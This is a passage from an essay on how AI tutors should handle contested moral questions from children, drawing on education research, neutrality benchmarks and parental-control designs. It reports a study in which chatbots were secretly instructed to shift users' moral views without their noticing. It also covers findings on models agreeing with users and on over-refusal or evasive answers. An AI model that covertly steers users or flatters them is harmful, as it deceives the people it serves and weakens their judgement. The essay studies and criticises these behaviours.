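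Defenders replied that a teacher who withholds a judgement isn't claiming there is no right answer. They also pointed out that the method openly favours some values, such as thinking before choosing and letting others choose. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the pupil, who hears only what the teacher says. Howard Kirschenbaum, one of the method's main promoters, later recommended combining it with direct teaching of values such as honesty.

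The method may have had too little effect to justify either the hopes or the fears. Alan Lockwood reviewed the research in 1978 and found little sound evidence that the method changed pupils' values. ASCD's review, 15 years later, describes the findings as highly consistent in showing no significant changes. Researchers had looked for effects on pupils' self-concept, dogmatism, behaviour and thinking about values, among other things. For any one of these, the predicted change seldom appeared in more than a fifth of the studies. If the lessons had turned large numbers of children into relativists, some of these measures might have detected it, though a dogmatism scale is a rough instrument for the purpose.

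### Why full neutrality is out of reach

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no reply can be completely neutral. A tutor that presents every side fairly is acting on a belief in tolerance, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are positions too, including the view that the morality of abortion depends on how far along the pregnancy is. A tutor that says nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. Because a language model's wording is partly random, its replies can be balanced on average even if the one a child reads is slanted.

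Fisher and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for more neutrality rather than perfect neutrality, and describe eight ways to do this. The eight methods are meant for political topics, but each can be applied to the girl's question.

| Approach | What the girl would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message that the tutor can't discuss abortion | She learns nothing about it |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as how an embryo develops | The facts can sound like an answer |
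| Reasonable pluralism | The main views, as in the sample reply | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | One view, with a label saying that it is one-sided | The view can influence her despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other child | It ignores her circumstances |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches her own leanings | It strengthens whatever she already thinks |
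| System transparency | Any answer, plus a published account of the tutor's leanings | She probably won't read the account |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice among tutors with different leanings | Her school may choose for her |

A company can combine some of these approaches. Reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality go well together, because then a girl who has mentioned her church hears the same range of views as one who hasn't. Reflective neutrality suits children least, because they are still working out what they think.

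A tutor that avoids a moral question can still convey a view. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the model replies with the current share, the user may take it as an endorsement. Similarly, a tutor that answers the girl by stating how late in pregnancy the law allows abortion might leave her thinking that abortion is fine until then.

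Refusal is easy to understand and keeps the tutor from saying anything slanted about abortion. But a refusal also conveys something, as it would have for Rori's pupils. If the tutor helps the girl write a debate speech for one side and refuses to help with the other, it has taken a side without stating an opinion. Refusal can also hurt the children who most need an answer. Fisher and colleagues warn that it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. If the girl whose classmates shut her out asked whether they were allowed to treat her that way, a tutor that never discusses religion could not answer her.

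### Testing whether a model is even-handed

Anthropic tests its models with pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite political positions. Its published example uses Democratic and Republican healthcare policy, but the method works just as well for abortion. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of legal abortion, and the other for one against it. Another AI model then grades the two replies together.

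The main score measures even-handedness. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for legal abortion and a few bullet points against it, the pair of essays scores badly, even if every sentence is accurate. A second score records whether each essay acknowledges the other side's case, and a third records whether the model refused either request.

Anthropic ran 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics in November 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. These four scores are too close to rank. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Newer models have come out, so these scores are weak evidence about the chatbots children use today.

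The comparison also wasn't quite equal. The Claude models ran with the instructions Anthropic gives them in its own app, which tell them to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic found that such instructions can change the results appreciably. This matters because Anthropic doesn't require firms that build tutors on Claude to keep it even-handed.

A high score would not guarantee the girl a balanced reply, because the test mainly measures whether a model helps both sides equally, and she may only ever ask from one side. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model in the test, but did so in only 46% of its replies. Leaving them out is reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay. But a child who asks why abortion is wrong could get an excellent answer and never hear that anyone disagrees, and the replies would still count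 as even-handed on the test if another child got an equally good answer to the opposite question.

### Asking both sides whether they approve

Stray and colleagues define a neutral reply as one that people on opposing sides approve of as much as possible, and about equally. They recruited 7,434 Americans and asked each for a position on four of 20 disputed issues. Each person then read and rated one AI reply on each of those four issues. The replies came from five companies' models and answered questions adapted from Reddit posts.

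Each reply gets two scores between 0 and 1, s₁ and s₂, for its average approval on each side. The researchers discard any reply if another scores higher on one side and no lower on the other. They then pick the remaining reply with the smallest gap between its scores, |s₁ − s₂|.

Averaged across all 20 issues, replies written for the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals. Replies written for the liberal side scored 0.47 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals. Balanced replies, with a short paragraph for each side, scored 0.68 and 0.69. Grok's ordinary replies were just as even, at 0.60 and 0.61, but they are ruled out because both sides preferred the balanced ones. Of the remaining three, the balanced replies had by far the smallest gap between the two sides' scores. When the researchers looked at each issue separately, the balanced reply was the most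 neutral on 12 of the 20.

On average, people's approval of a balanced reply was less than 10% lower than their approval of one that took their own side, which is encouraging for a company that worries about losing customers. By default, four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives, so a company that wants balance may have to instruct its model explicitly.

On abortion, one of the harder issues, the balanced reply lost 26% of conservatives' approval. Stray and colleagues attribute losses of this size to people who disliked seeing the other side included at all. The exact figure is uncertain because, by simple division, fewer than 200 people rated the balanced replies on abortion, and only some were on the conservative side. The researchers also sorted people by whether they think abortion should be legal, which is a different question from the girl's. Some participants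 complained that replies on various issues applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, which felt dehumanising. A tutor could easily make that mistake with abortion.

Stray and colleagues think the purpose of neutrality is to earn both sides' trust, and approval is a good measure of that. But the result depends on whom the researchers ask and how they count them. Their method gives each side equal weight, whatever its size. If a company applied it to questions about eating meat, the AI's reply would have to please vegetarians as much as everybody else, and plenty of farmers would call that biased. Stray and colleagues allow for weighting the sides by size, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

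### A test made for tutors

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed specifically for AI tutors. It lists 48 ways a tutor can harm learning, including making biased or one-sided claims and presenting a single perspective as universally settled. It reports results for 11 models on 3,135 single questions and 2,820 longer conversations.

Hazra and colleagues don't report how often the models were one-sided. They count one-sided claims together with three other problems, including pseudoscience and misleading scientific explanations, and give only a combined failure rate, which averaged 61% on single questions and 12% in longer conversations. The questions also all came from mathematics, physics and chemistry, where there is usually one right answer. For a question about the price of 15 brown socks, for example, offering two perspectives would be a mistake. To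 test one-sidedness properly, researchers would need to add questions on which people disagree.

None of these tests used child readers or set out to collect children's questions. Anthropic relied on AI graders. Stray and colleagues relied on adults, and took some of their questions from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", though most of its users are not young children. Hazra and colleagues had a model write the pupils' questions, and their reviewers checked whether an undergraduate might plausibly ask them. A reply that adults find balanced could still confuse a 12-year-old or make her think the tutor favours one view.

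### False balance

False balance means presenting a settled question as open, and models have done it. Fisher and colleagues turned the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions, which they thought a model should answer plainly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 33 of them and avoided another eight. GPT-4o did better, answering 31 plainly. Both models are long out of date, but a company that trains a model to be balanced about abortion still has to make sure that it doesn't treat settled questions the same way.

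The girl's question about her classmate shows the danger of presenting two sides. The tutor would have to give reasons for shutting the other girl out, and a child looking for permission to do that would find it in those reasons.

People will disagree about whether a balanced reply about eating meat is a case of false balance. Someone who thinks that farming animals is a moral catastrophe will object to giving the other side equal space, but such complaints are common and don't prove much. One of Stray and colleagues' participants rejected a balanced reply about school vouchers, government money for private school fees, saying there weren't two sides to consider. A balanced reply about meat at least presents the case against eating it to a child who might not hear it at home.

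A tutor that always presents exactly two sides will also leave out some people's views. The sample reply includes people in between, but not someone who thinks the question is entirely for the woman and her doctor to decide. The tutor can't cover every view, since a 12-year-old won't read eight paragraphs, but it could say in one sentence that there are others and offer to describe them.

### The child who hears that anything goes

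The charge against values clarification applies to an AI tutor too, perhaps more strongly. The fact that people disagree about a moral question doesn't mean it has no right answer, and neither a bishop nor an abortion-rights campaigner would accept that it has none. But a 12-year-old could easily slide from one idea to the other, especially if her tutor answers every moral question with "many people believe" and "other people believe". After a year of this, she might reasonably decide that morality is a matter of taste.

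It would help if the tutor answered settled moral questions plainly, because the child would see that it doesn't treat every moral question as open. When asked about abortion, the tutor could also add: "People on both sides think there's a right answer, and that the others have got it wrong." This is true of most people who feel strongly about abortion and favours neither side, and the child would learn from it that the question is worth thinking about.

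A company could cheaply test whether such a sentence works by showing children of different ages the reply with and without it, then asking them whether anybody can be mistaken about abortion. It should also ask the children what they believe the tutor's own view is, because the pupils Elliott interviewed were sure they knew their teacher's opinion, although he had only handed out the readings.

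## Guiding children to reason for themselves

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg opposed teaching children lists of virtues, but he also worried about pupils deciding that anything is acceptable. In a 1971 talk, *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, he described a junior high school teacher who often discussed cheating with her class. She let pupils build their own arguments, and they kept concluding that cheating was all right. Kohlberg thought she would be indoctrinating them if she imposed her own values, but also if she taught them that all values are relative. He wanted teachers to help pupils reason better about moral questions, and he believed teachers could do this without dictating the conclusion. An AI tutor could try this by offering questions and prompts while the child does the reasoning.

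### Kohlberg's six stages

To define better moral reasoning, Kohlberg interviewed children about moral dilemmas, starting with 72 boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) describes the best-known dilemma. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist wants $2,000 for a dose of the one drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half, and the druggist won't let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg was less interested in whether the boys approved than in their reasons, which he sorted into six stages.

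| Stage | What makes an action right | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | Serving your own interests and making fair deals | His wife might return the favour one day |
| 3 | Having good motives towards people close to you | He loved his wife and wanted to save her |
| 4 | Keeping society in order | If everyone broke the law, there would be chaos |
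| 5 | Protecting basic rights and changing laws democratically | Her life matters more than the druggist's property |
| 6 | Following principles that respect everyone equally | Even the druggist would agree if he might have been the wife |

Kohlberg claimed that people in every culture go through the stages in this order, though he found so few who reasoned consistently at stage 6 that he stopped scoring it. On his theory, children move up when they meet a challenge that their current way of thinking can't handle. A girl who thinks eating meat is fine because everybody does it might not know how to answer if someone asks whether slavery was fine when everybody accepted it.

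### Teaching by dilemma

In the 1960s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel tested which arguments help children advance in their moral reasoning. Boys gained more from hearing reasoning one stage above their own than from reasoning two stages above or one below, although each boy had only one session. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, turned this into a way of teaching. He gave a class of 11- and 12-year-olds dilemmas to argue about, let them do most of the talking, and supported arguments one stage above those most of the class used. After 12 weeks, more than half the children had moved up a full stage.

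Blatt and Kohlberg published this result in 1975, along with a second study of older and younger pupils in ordinary schools. Later attempts had smaller effects, usually a third of a stage or less. In *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers* (Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1977), regular teachers ran the discussions, and pupils moved up substantially in some classrooms but not in others.

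*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) combined 55 studies of moral education that used the Defining Issues Test, a written test James Rest based on Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People read a dilemma, rate 12 considerations and rank the four most important. Their main score is the share of the ranking that goes to considerations from the highest stages. Discussing dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. Across all types of programme, the effect was about 0.2 for junior high school-age pupils and 0.6 for adults. Programmes lasting 3 to 12 weeks worked best, and very short ones did almost nothing, so one chat with an AI tutor would probably do little for a child's reasoning.

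The test measures whether people recognise a sophisticated reason. A child could learn to do that from a few weeks of hearing such reasons and still be unable to produce one herself. *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited*, which advocates a later version of the method, reports a correlation of 0.40 for dilemma discussion. This is equivalent to an effect of almost 0.9 standard deviations, about twice the figure from the 55 studies. The lower figure is safer to plan with because it comes from a review that also covered rival methods.

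### Care, intuition and conduct

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected that his stages put justice above care. *In a Different Voice* (1982) describes Amy, an 11-year-old who thought Heinz shouldn't steal the drug because he might go to prison and be unable to look after his wife if she got ill again. Amy wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk it over. Her answer scored badly on Kohlberg's scale, although she had noticed something that boys who weighed life against property had missed. Kohlberg accepted that care was a distinct moral outlook but denied that women scored lower than men of similar education and work experience, and most later studies support him. A tutor can take Gilligan's point without settling that dispute. When the girl asks about her classmate, "How do you think she's feeling?" is as good a question as "Is it fair?"

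A deeper objection comes from Jonathan Haidt, who argued in 2001 that people mostly judge by intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In one of his studies, people heard about a family who cooked and ate their dog after a car killed it. Many called this wrong even though they couldn't point to anyone it harmed. If Haidt is right, a tutor that asks the girl why she thinks something will often get a reason she has just made up. Asking may still be worthwhile, because Haidt believes that people change one another's intuitions by talking. But he thinks they seldom change their own by reflecting alone, which is close to what a child does when she talks to a chatbot.

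Better reasoning also may not change what children do. Kohlberg reports a national poll in which 75% of American adults said it was wrong for Heinz to steal the drug, though most said they might do it. Augusto Blasi reviewed dozens of studies in 1980 and found that people who reasoned at higher stages tended to behave only slightly better.

The evidence on teaching about meat is better than on most moral questions. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) randomly assigned over a thousand Californian university students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29% of the charity group. The share of the meat group's campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the charity group's stayed the same. A discussion can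 therefore change what people eat, but the meat group had read an article that argued for vegetarianism, so the study is better evidence about directive teaching than about letting students reason for themselves.

### What children can already tell apart

Asking a nine-year-old for moral reasons would be pointless if she thought "wrong" just meant "punished". Kohlberg's first stage suggests that many young children do think this. He built on the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who found that children under about 10 judge actions by their results. As Crain recounts, they think a boy who breaks 15 cups while helping his mother has done worse than one who breaks a single cup while stealing cookies.

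Turiel came to think Kohlberg had underestimated young children. He and Larry Nucci, among others, asked children whether various actions would still be wrong if there were no rule against them. Even most preschoolers said hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but they thought many other school rules mattered only because somebody had made them. Nucci asked older children from Mennonite and Orthodox Jewish families a similar question about God. Most thought working on the Sabbath would be all right if God had made no rule about it, but that stealing would be wrong even if God had not forbidden it.

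At four, Kohlberg's son refused to eat meat because he thought it was bad to kill animals. His parents argued with him about justified and unjustified killing, but he stayed a vegetarian for six months. He can't have got the idea from fear of punishment, since his parents wanted him to eat meat.

A child who says that stealing is wrong "because you'd get in trouble" may therefore have a better reason than she can put into words. A tutor can find out by asking whether stealing would be all right if nobody got in trouble. This works less well for eating meat, because people disagree about whether it is a moral matter. Some families treat it as one, while others treat it as a religious rule, a custom or a matter of taste. Nucci found that children also regard some choices as their own business, such as whom they befriend. The girl may think of the classmate question that way, in which case a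 tutor would have to help her see that someone else gets hurt.

### Two trials of Philosophy for Children

The most widely tested way of getting young children to reason together is Philosophy for Children, which the American philosopher Matthew Lipman developed around 1970. A class starts with a story or film, then discusses an idea it raises, such as truth, fairness or bullying. The teacher keeps the discussion going and asks for reasons.

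Early studies were small and encouraging. Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2015), in *Philosophy for Children*, cite a review that found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations on a mixture of outcomes. They point out that some of the studies used a reasoning test written for Lipman's institute, which probably favoured children who had taken his course.

Gorard and colleagues then ran a much larger trial in England. They randomly assigned 48 primary schools to start the programme in 2013 or carry on as usual. After a year of roughly weekly sessions, pupils in the programme schools were ahead by 0.12 standard deviations in reading and 0.10 in maths, which the researchers translated into two months' extra progress. Poorer pupils gained more. The programme cost about £16 per pupil.

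The Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that paid for the trial, then funded a second one, reported in *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021). It compared 75 schools that had the programme with 123 that didn't. The programme did not improve reading or maths, either for poorer pupils or for others.

Chance is probably the main reason for the difference. Camden, in *EEF defends philosophy report*, reports a complaint that Gorard and colleagues had not tested whether their result could be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests that it could be. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between schools, which is fairly typical, a trial of 48 schools has a margin of error of about 0.2 standard deviations, and both gains were smaller than that. The foundation rated the first result as moderately secure, three out of five, and the second as five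 out of five. According to its protocol, *Regrant Philosophy for children*, the second trial was run because the first included only a small number of schools.

How schools ran the programme may also explain some of it. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial*, 35 of the 75 schools were not running the programme at the expected level after two years, and six of those weren't running it at all. A company might see an opportunity here, because an AI tutor could keep running the programme after a head teacher leaves. But teachers also needed time to learn to lead these discussions well, and an AI tutor that leads them badly will do so in every school that uses it.

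Neither trial was designed to measure moral reasoning, so a tutor company can learn little about it from them. The closest measure was a pair of survey questions in the second trial, which asked pupils whether they explained their ideas well and whether they could work with somebody who disagreed with them. The programme made no difference to their answers, although 96% of the teachers felt that pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions. Either the teachers saw something the questions missed, or they saw what they hoped to see. In *Can ‘Philosophy for Children’ Improve Primary School Attainment?*, Gorard, Siddiqui and See (2016) make the more modest case that a school that values reasoning for its own sake can spend time on the programme without harming its results, and the second trial supports this.

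### A conversation about meat

In *Productive Discussion Moves in Groups Addressing Controversial Issues*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what people say in good discussions. They recorded 51 South Korean undergraduates discussing dilemmas about household robots in groups of three, sorted the students' remarks into 14 types, and rated each discussion on how far the group considered different perspectives and brought them together.

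Discussions scored higher when students drew on their own feelings and experiences, and when they admitted that a question was hard. In the best groups, personal stories also tended to lead to evidence. Discussions scored lower when students summarised and extended one another's points more, perhaps because remarks like "So you're saying..." often replaced disagreement. These are correlations among university students. With 14 types of remark tested, one could easily pass the statistical test by chance, and two of the three clear results passed only narrowly. Still, chatbots often repeat a user's opinion back in better English, and a tutor that mostly does this with a child isn't helping her think.

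Suppose a girl stops her homework on food chains to ask her tutor whether eating meat is wrong. The tutor could guide her through the question in six steps.

The first step is to ask for the child's view. The tutor writes, "That's a hard one, and people disagree about it. What do you think at the moment? It's fine not to be sure." She replies that it's probably OK, because animals eat each other.

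Next, the tutor asks for her reason. She has already given part of it, so the tutor asks, "Why does that make it OK for us?" She answers that it's natural and that nobody blames a lion.

The tutor then gives an example that her reason doesn't seem to fit. "Gulls steal food from other birds, and nobody blames them either. Would it be OK for you to steal someone's lunch?" She answers no, because people can choose. But she adds that everyone in her family eats meat, and they aren't bad people.

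The conversation has included only one side so far, so the tutor introduces another. "Good people can disagree about this, so you don't have to decide that anybody's bad. Someone who's given up meat might say that pigs can be frightened and hurt, and that most of us don't need to eat them. What might your family say to that?" The girl says that her uncle's sheep have a nice life and wouldn't be alive at all if nobody ate lamb.

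To check her understanding, the tutor asks her to give the best reason on each side in her own words. She writes that animals can suffer and we could eat something else, but that eating them might be all right if they've had a good life.

The tutor then ends the discussion by saying, "Those are both serious reasons, and you don't have to choose today. It might be interesting to ask your uncle. Shall we get back to food chains?"

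The girl doesn't reach a verdict, but she has dropped a weak reason and found a stronger one from her own family. She also spoke more than she would have if the tutor had summarized the main views. The tutor had to know when to stop, because a sixth or seventh question would have started to feel like an interrogation, and the girl had homework to finish.

The same steps might go badly with her other questions. A 12-year-old may have no view on abortion and know few of the facts, so the tutor would have to explain a good deal before she could reason about it. If somebody in her family has had an abortion, "Why do you think that?" could be painful to read. On the question about her classmate, the tutor may run into the same trouble as Kohlberg's teacher. If the girl reasons her way to the conclusion that shutting someone out is fine, the tutor has to either leave her with that view or tell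 her she's wrong. Hand's position implies that it should tell her, since the arguments on that question are decisive. A company that won't let its tutor do this is treating every moral question as open.

### How well AI models can do this

ChatGPT's Study Mode already teaches schoolwork this way, using guiding questions, hints and checks of understanding so that students work through a problem instead of copying the solution. OpenAI reports "promising gains in student performance" from an early evaluation, but doesn't mention any test of Study Mode on moral questions. Success in algebra may not carry over to them. When a pupil solves an equation step by step, the tutor can use the correct answer to guide her and catch her mistakes. If it handles the meat question the same way, it will lead her to whichever answer the model treats as correct.

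To guide a child, a model also has to identify what is at stake in a moral question. *MOREBENCH* (2025) tests this with 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat a friend's unappetising meal, or how an AI agent should share out scarce medicine. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about the dilemmas, at least 20 for each. Another AI model then checked which criteria each model's reasoning met. The researchers mainly graded the reasoning that models write out before they answer, or summaries of it where companies don't release the original.

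Models were good at avoiding harmful advice but much worse at weighing considerations against each other. GPT-5 met 85% of the criteria for avoiding harm but 52% of those for weighing considerations. Claude Opus 4.1 met 43% of the weighing criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Pro met 27%. In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini did not identify that players who rely too much on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves.

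These scores look worse than they are. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning, in about 500 words, and it scored only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1 on the same benchmark. Companies have since replaced all three models. The benchmark also rewards some things that this policy would discourage. Claude Opus 4.1 met just 32% of the criteria for a helpful outcome, partly because the Claude models tended to analyse the considerations and suggest a compromise instead of giving concrete steps. A tutor meant to let the girl decide about meat for herself should hold back in much the same way, though someone with a decision to make might find that frustrating.

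Benchmarks of this kind don't show whether a model can help someone else reason. An AI tutor could write an excellent essay on the ethics of eating meat and still ask a 12-year-old questions she can't follow.

### Questions that lead

A tutor that only asks questions can still push a child towards an answer. *AI-driven formative assessment and adaptive learning in data-science education* (2025) gives sample prompts for a chatbot meant to teach ethics by questioning. In one, the chatbot asks what would happen if a data scientist knowingly threw out conflicting data, then adds, "How might this affect the trust in their research?" The question leads students to answer that the scientist did wrong. This is harmless because hiding inconvenient data is wrong, but a question about eating meat, on which people disagree, could lead children to one answer in the same way.

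In the conversation above, the gull example counted against eating meat. If the girl had started by saying that eating meat is wrong, a fair tutor would have tested that view just as hard, perhaps by asking about people in the Arctic who can grow very little food. To check whether a tutor does this, a company would have to run the conversation hundreds of times with children, or simulated children, who start from opposite views, and compare how often each group changes its mind, since a single conversation can't show it.

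Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, suggest that people may not notice when a chatbot is trying to change their moral views. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral argument. Ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale when the first chatbot pushed for a stricter view, and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it pushed for a more lenient one. Both changes remained two weeks later, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

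The size of these changes is hard to trust because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but a study that also pushed some people away from the middle would be more convincing. The finding that people didn't notice the chatbot's influence matters more here, because a child who believes she worked out the answer herself has no reason to check it.

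### Agreeing with whatever the child says

A tutor can also fail by not pushing at all. Perez and colleagues found that models tend to agree with their users. A tutor with this tendency would have praised the girl's point about lions and gone back to food chains, leaving her more confident in a bad argument.

Developers can help, for example by instructing the tutor to raise at least one counterexample before it praises a conclusion. But a tutor that objects to everything is tiresome, and some children will give in just to end the conversation. The tutor should focus its challenges on the child's reasons and leave her room to keep her view. It should also concede when she answers a counterexample well, because otherwise she will learn that reasoning with it is useless.

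### Without classmates

Kohlberg and Lipman both meant children to reason with one another. In the study by Colby and colleagues, pupils were more likely to move up a stage in classes that held more discussions and had pupils at a wider range of stages. A child alone with a tutor doesn't hear classmates make arguments slightly more advanced than her own. The tutor can supply such arguments, and in principle could match them to her level more accurately than a teacher with 30 pupils. But it cannot be a friend who is upset by what she said, and a large part of the purpose of these lessons is to teach children to disagree with someone and stay on good terms.

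One way around this is to have the AI join the children's group. *Agents of ViTAL* (Burriss, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which pupils decide together whether a fictional school should adopt an AI tool that gives feedback in class. The players interview the school's teachers, pupils and IT staff, then rank the tool's risks and benefits and debate the ranking in a group chat. A chatbot called EthicsBot joins the chat and asks them to clarify their reasoning or consider another point of view, but doesn't supply answers.

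This is probably the closest anyone has come to a trial of AI-led moral discussion with minors, though it is not very close to one. Eighty ninth-graders, mostly 14 or 15, tried the game in four classes. Burriss and colleagues report strong engagement and substantive ethical reasoning, but they had no comparison group and give no measurements. EthicsBot's lines also came from a script. High school students are helping to design a version that runs on a language model, and they have warned that pupils may rely on it too much.

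### Families who don't want their child to weigh it up

Some parents will object to this policy, even though it seems fair to every family because the tutor never says who is right. They believe that God or their tradition has already answered certain questions, and that a child should learn the answers before she learns to argue about them. An article from the Catholic Education Resource Center complains that American schools, which once saw their main moral task as handing down what earlier generations had learned, began rushing new methods into classrooms in the 1960s. It contrasts this with medical research, where scientists test new treatments on adult volunteers instead of rounding up children.

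Kohlberg's stages give these parents some grounds for suspicion. Someone who says that life is sacred because the Bible teaches it is reasoning at stage 4, according to Crain, while someone who works out for themselves which rights a society should protect is at stage 5. The scale ranks independent judgement above faithfulness to a religious authority. Kohlberg thought he could justify that ranking, but it is a moral position, and a devout parent doesn't have to accept it. The Defining Issues Test uses the same ranking, so a programme that raises children's scores may partly be moving them away from how their parents think about morality.

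A tutor can reduce the conflict by accepting "my religion says so" as a reason. If the girl gives it, the tutor could ask what her religion teaches about animals and why, as many religious teachers would. It could also skip the counter-case unless she wants one. This would satisfy parents who want their child to understand her faith, but not those who think a 12-year-old shouldn't treat the matter as hers to decide, because the tutor starts by asking her what she thinks.

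## Deferring to parents

Some parents may want a tutor to teach their daughter biology but not to ask what she thinks about abortion. A company could accommodate them by leaving contested moral questions to the family, but its tutor would still have to reply when the girl asks whether abortion is wrong. The company could have the tutor send her to her parents, or it could let them block the topic or choose the values the tutor teaches.

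### Sending the child back to her parents

With this design, parents enter nothing. The company decides which moral questions belong to families, and the tutor passes those on. The girl might see this:

"People have strong beliefs about that, and families see it differently. It's a good question to ask your mum or dad, or another adult you trust. I can explain what an abortion is, if that would help."

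This design is cheap to build and works even if the company knows nothing about the family. But the company still needs a way to decide which questions are settled. If the tutor also told her to ask her parents about her classmate, it would be treating religious exclusion as a matter of family preference. The design also only works if she asks them. A 12-year-old who finds the subject embarrassing may ask a friend or another chatbot instead.

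Her parents may not know what to say either. *PACEE* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) interviewed five parents of children aged 3 to 6 about teaching children to handle emotions. All five wanted to keep the main role and use AI to fill the gaps, and all felt they lacked knowledge and practical techniques. The researchers therefore built an assistant for the parent rather than the child. While parent and child discuss something like performing on stage, the assistant suggests what the parent could say next, and afterwards it gives the parent feedback. In a trial with 16 families, it led to deeper conversations about emotions than an ordinary chatbot did.

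A five-year-old's stage fright is very different from a 12-year-old's question about abortion, and five parents who answered a notice on social media can't represent parents in general. But a tutor company could still use the idea by offering parents a page on what children of this age usually want to know about abortion and how to explain it. It should offer the page to every family in advance, because sending it on the evening the girl asked would reveal to her parents that she had asked.

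### Letting parents block topics

In this approach, a parent ticks "abortion" on a list, and the tutor declines any message that seems to be about it. The child sees something like "Your parents have asked me not to talk about abortion, but you could ask them." A vague reply such as "I can't help with that" would leave the child wondering whether they had done something wrong.

Blocking a whole topic removes much more than the moral question. A parent who blocks the topic of abortion only to keep a chatbot's opinions away from her daughter would also block help with a history essay on women's rights, and perhaps with homework on miscarriage. The company could let parents block only the moral question and leave the facts open, but the two can be hard to separate. For example, "When can a foetus feel pain?" is a factual question that people often ask for moral reasons.

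ChatGPT's parental controls are closer to this design than to the other two. Parents with a linked account can manage data, sensitive content, quiet hours and study hours, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced new alerts about eating disorders. But the sensitive-content setting presumably covers sexual and graphic material, not moral questions.

### Letting parents set the values

A parent could instead write a few sentences, such as "We're Catholic, and we believe human life is sacred from conception." The tutor company would add them to its developer instructions. Another family could enter the opposite belief and get the opposite answer. A menu of religions would be quicker, but the company would have to decide what each religion teaches, and Jews, Muslims and Catholics each disagree among themselves about abortion.

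The company would also have to decide whether the child still hears other views. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan distinguishes two kinds of school that people often confuse. One teaches the parents' worldview and hides the rest. The other teaches children about many ways of life but treats their parents' way as the true or best one. Lessons about racism show that the second kind is possible. Adults tell children what racists believe, and that some people still believe it, while making clear that it is wrong.

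A tutor that hid other views would tell the girl that abortion is wrong because life is sacred, and stop there. A more open one might write:

"Your family believes it's wrong because they think every human life is sacred from the start. Lots of people agree with them, and lots of others disagree because they think an embryo isn't a person yet, or that a woman should decide what happens to her own body. Your parents can tell you why this matters so much to them."

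This is milder than what Ebels-Duggan describes, because the tutor reports the family's belief without asserting it. Some parents would want the tutor to assert it, but reporting has the practical advantage that the sentence is true whichever family enters it.

### How much authority parents have

The political philosopher William Galston would give parents the most latitude. Galston (2012), in *Parents, Government, and Children*, appeals to expressive liberty, the value of being able to live by one's deepest understanding of what gives life meaning. For many people, that includes how they bring up their children. Galston thinks parents' authority has limits, because children have an interest in their own development and the state has an interest in civil order. He also thinks parents must accept that a child is a separate person who may turn out very different from them, and that they may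 not raise a child to be servile. But when parents clash with public authorities over schooling, he wants a strong presumption in the parents' favour, according to *Liberal Pluralism*, The American Prospect's review of his book.

Amy Gutmann divides authority over education among parents, teachers and the public, and gives none of them final authority. In *Democracy & Democratic Education* (1993), she argues that children must learn to take part in governing their society, so nobody, including a majority or a family, may use education to stifle rational discussion of different ways of life. She calls this principle nonrepression and adds that every child is owed an education that follows it. Such an education includes teaching toleration and truthfulness, so it isn't neutral.

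Gutmann also denies exclusive authority to "self-appointed vanguards who shield themselves from public accountability". A company that decided in private what millions of children hear about abortion would fit that description fairly well. Letting parents choose the settings would take some of this power away from the company, but Gutmann would still ask what role teachers and the public had.

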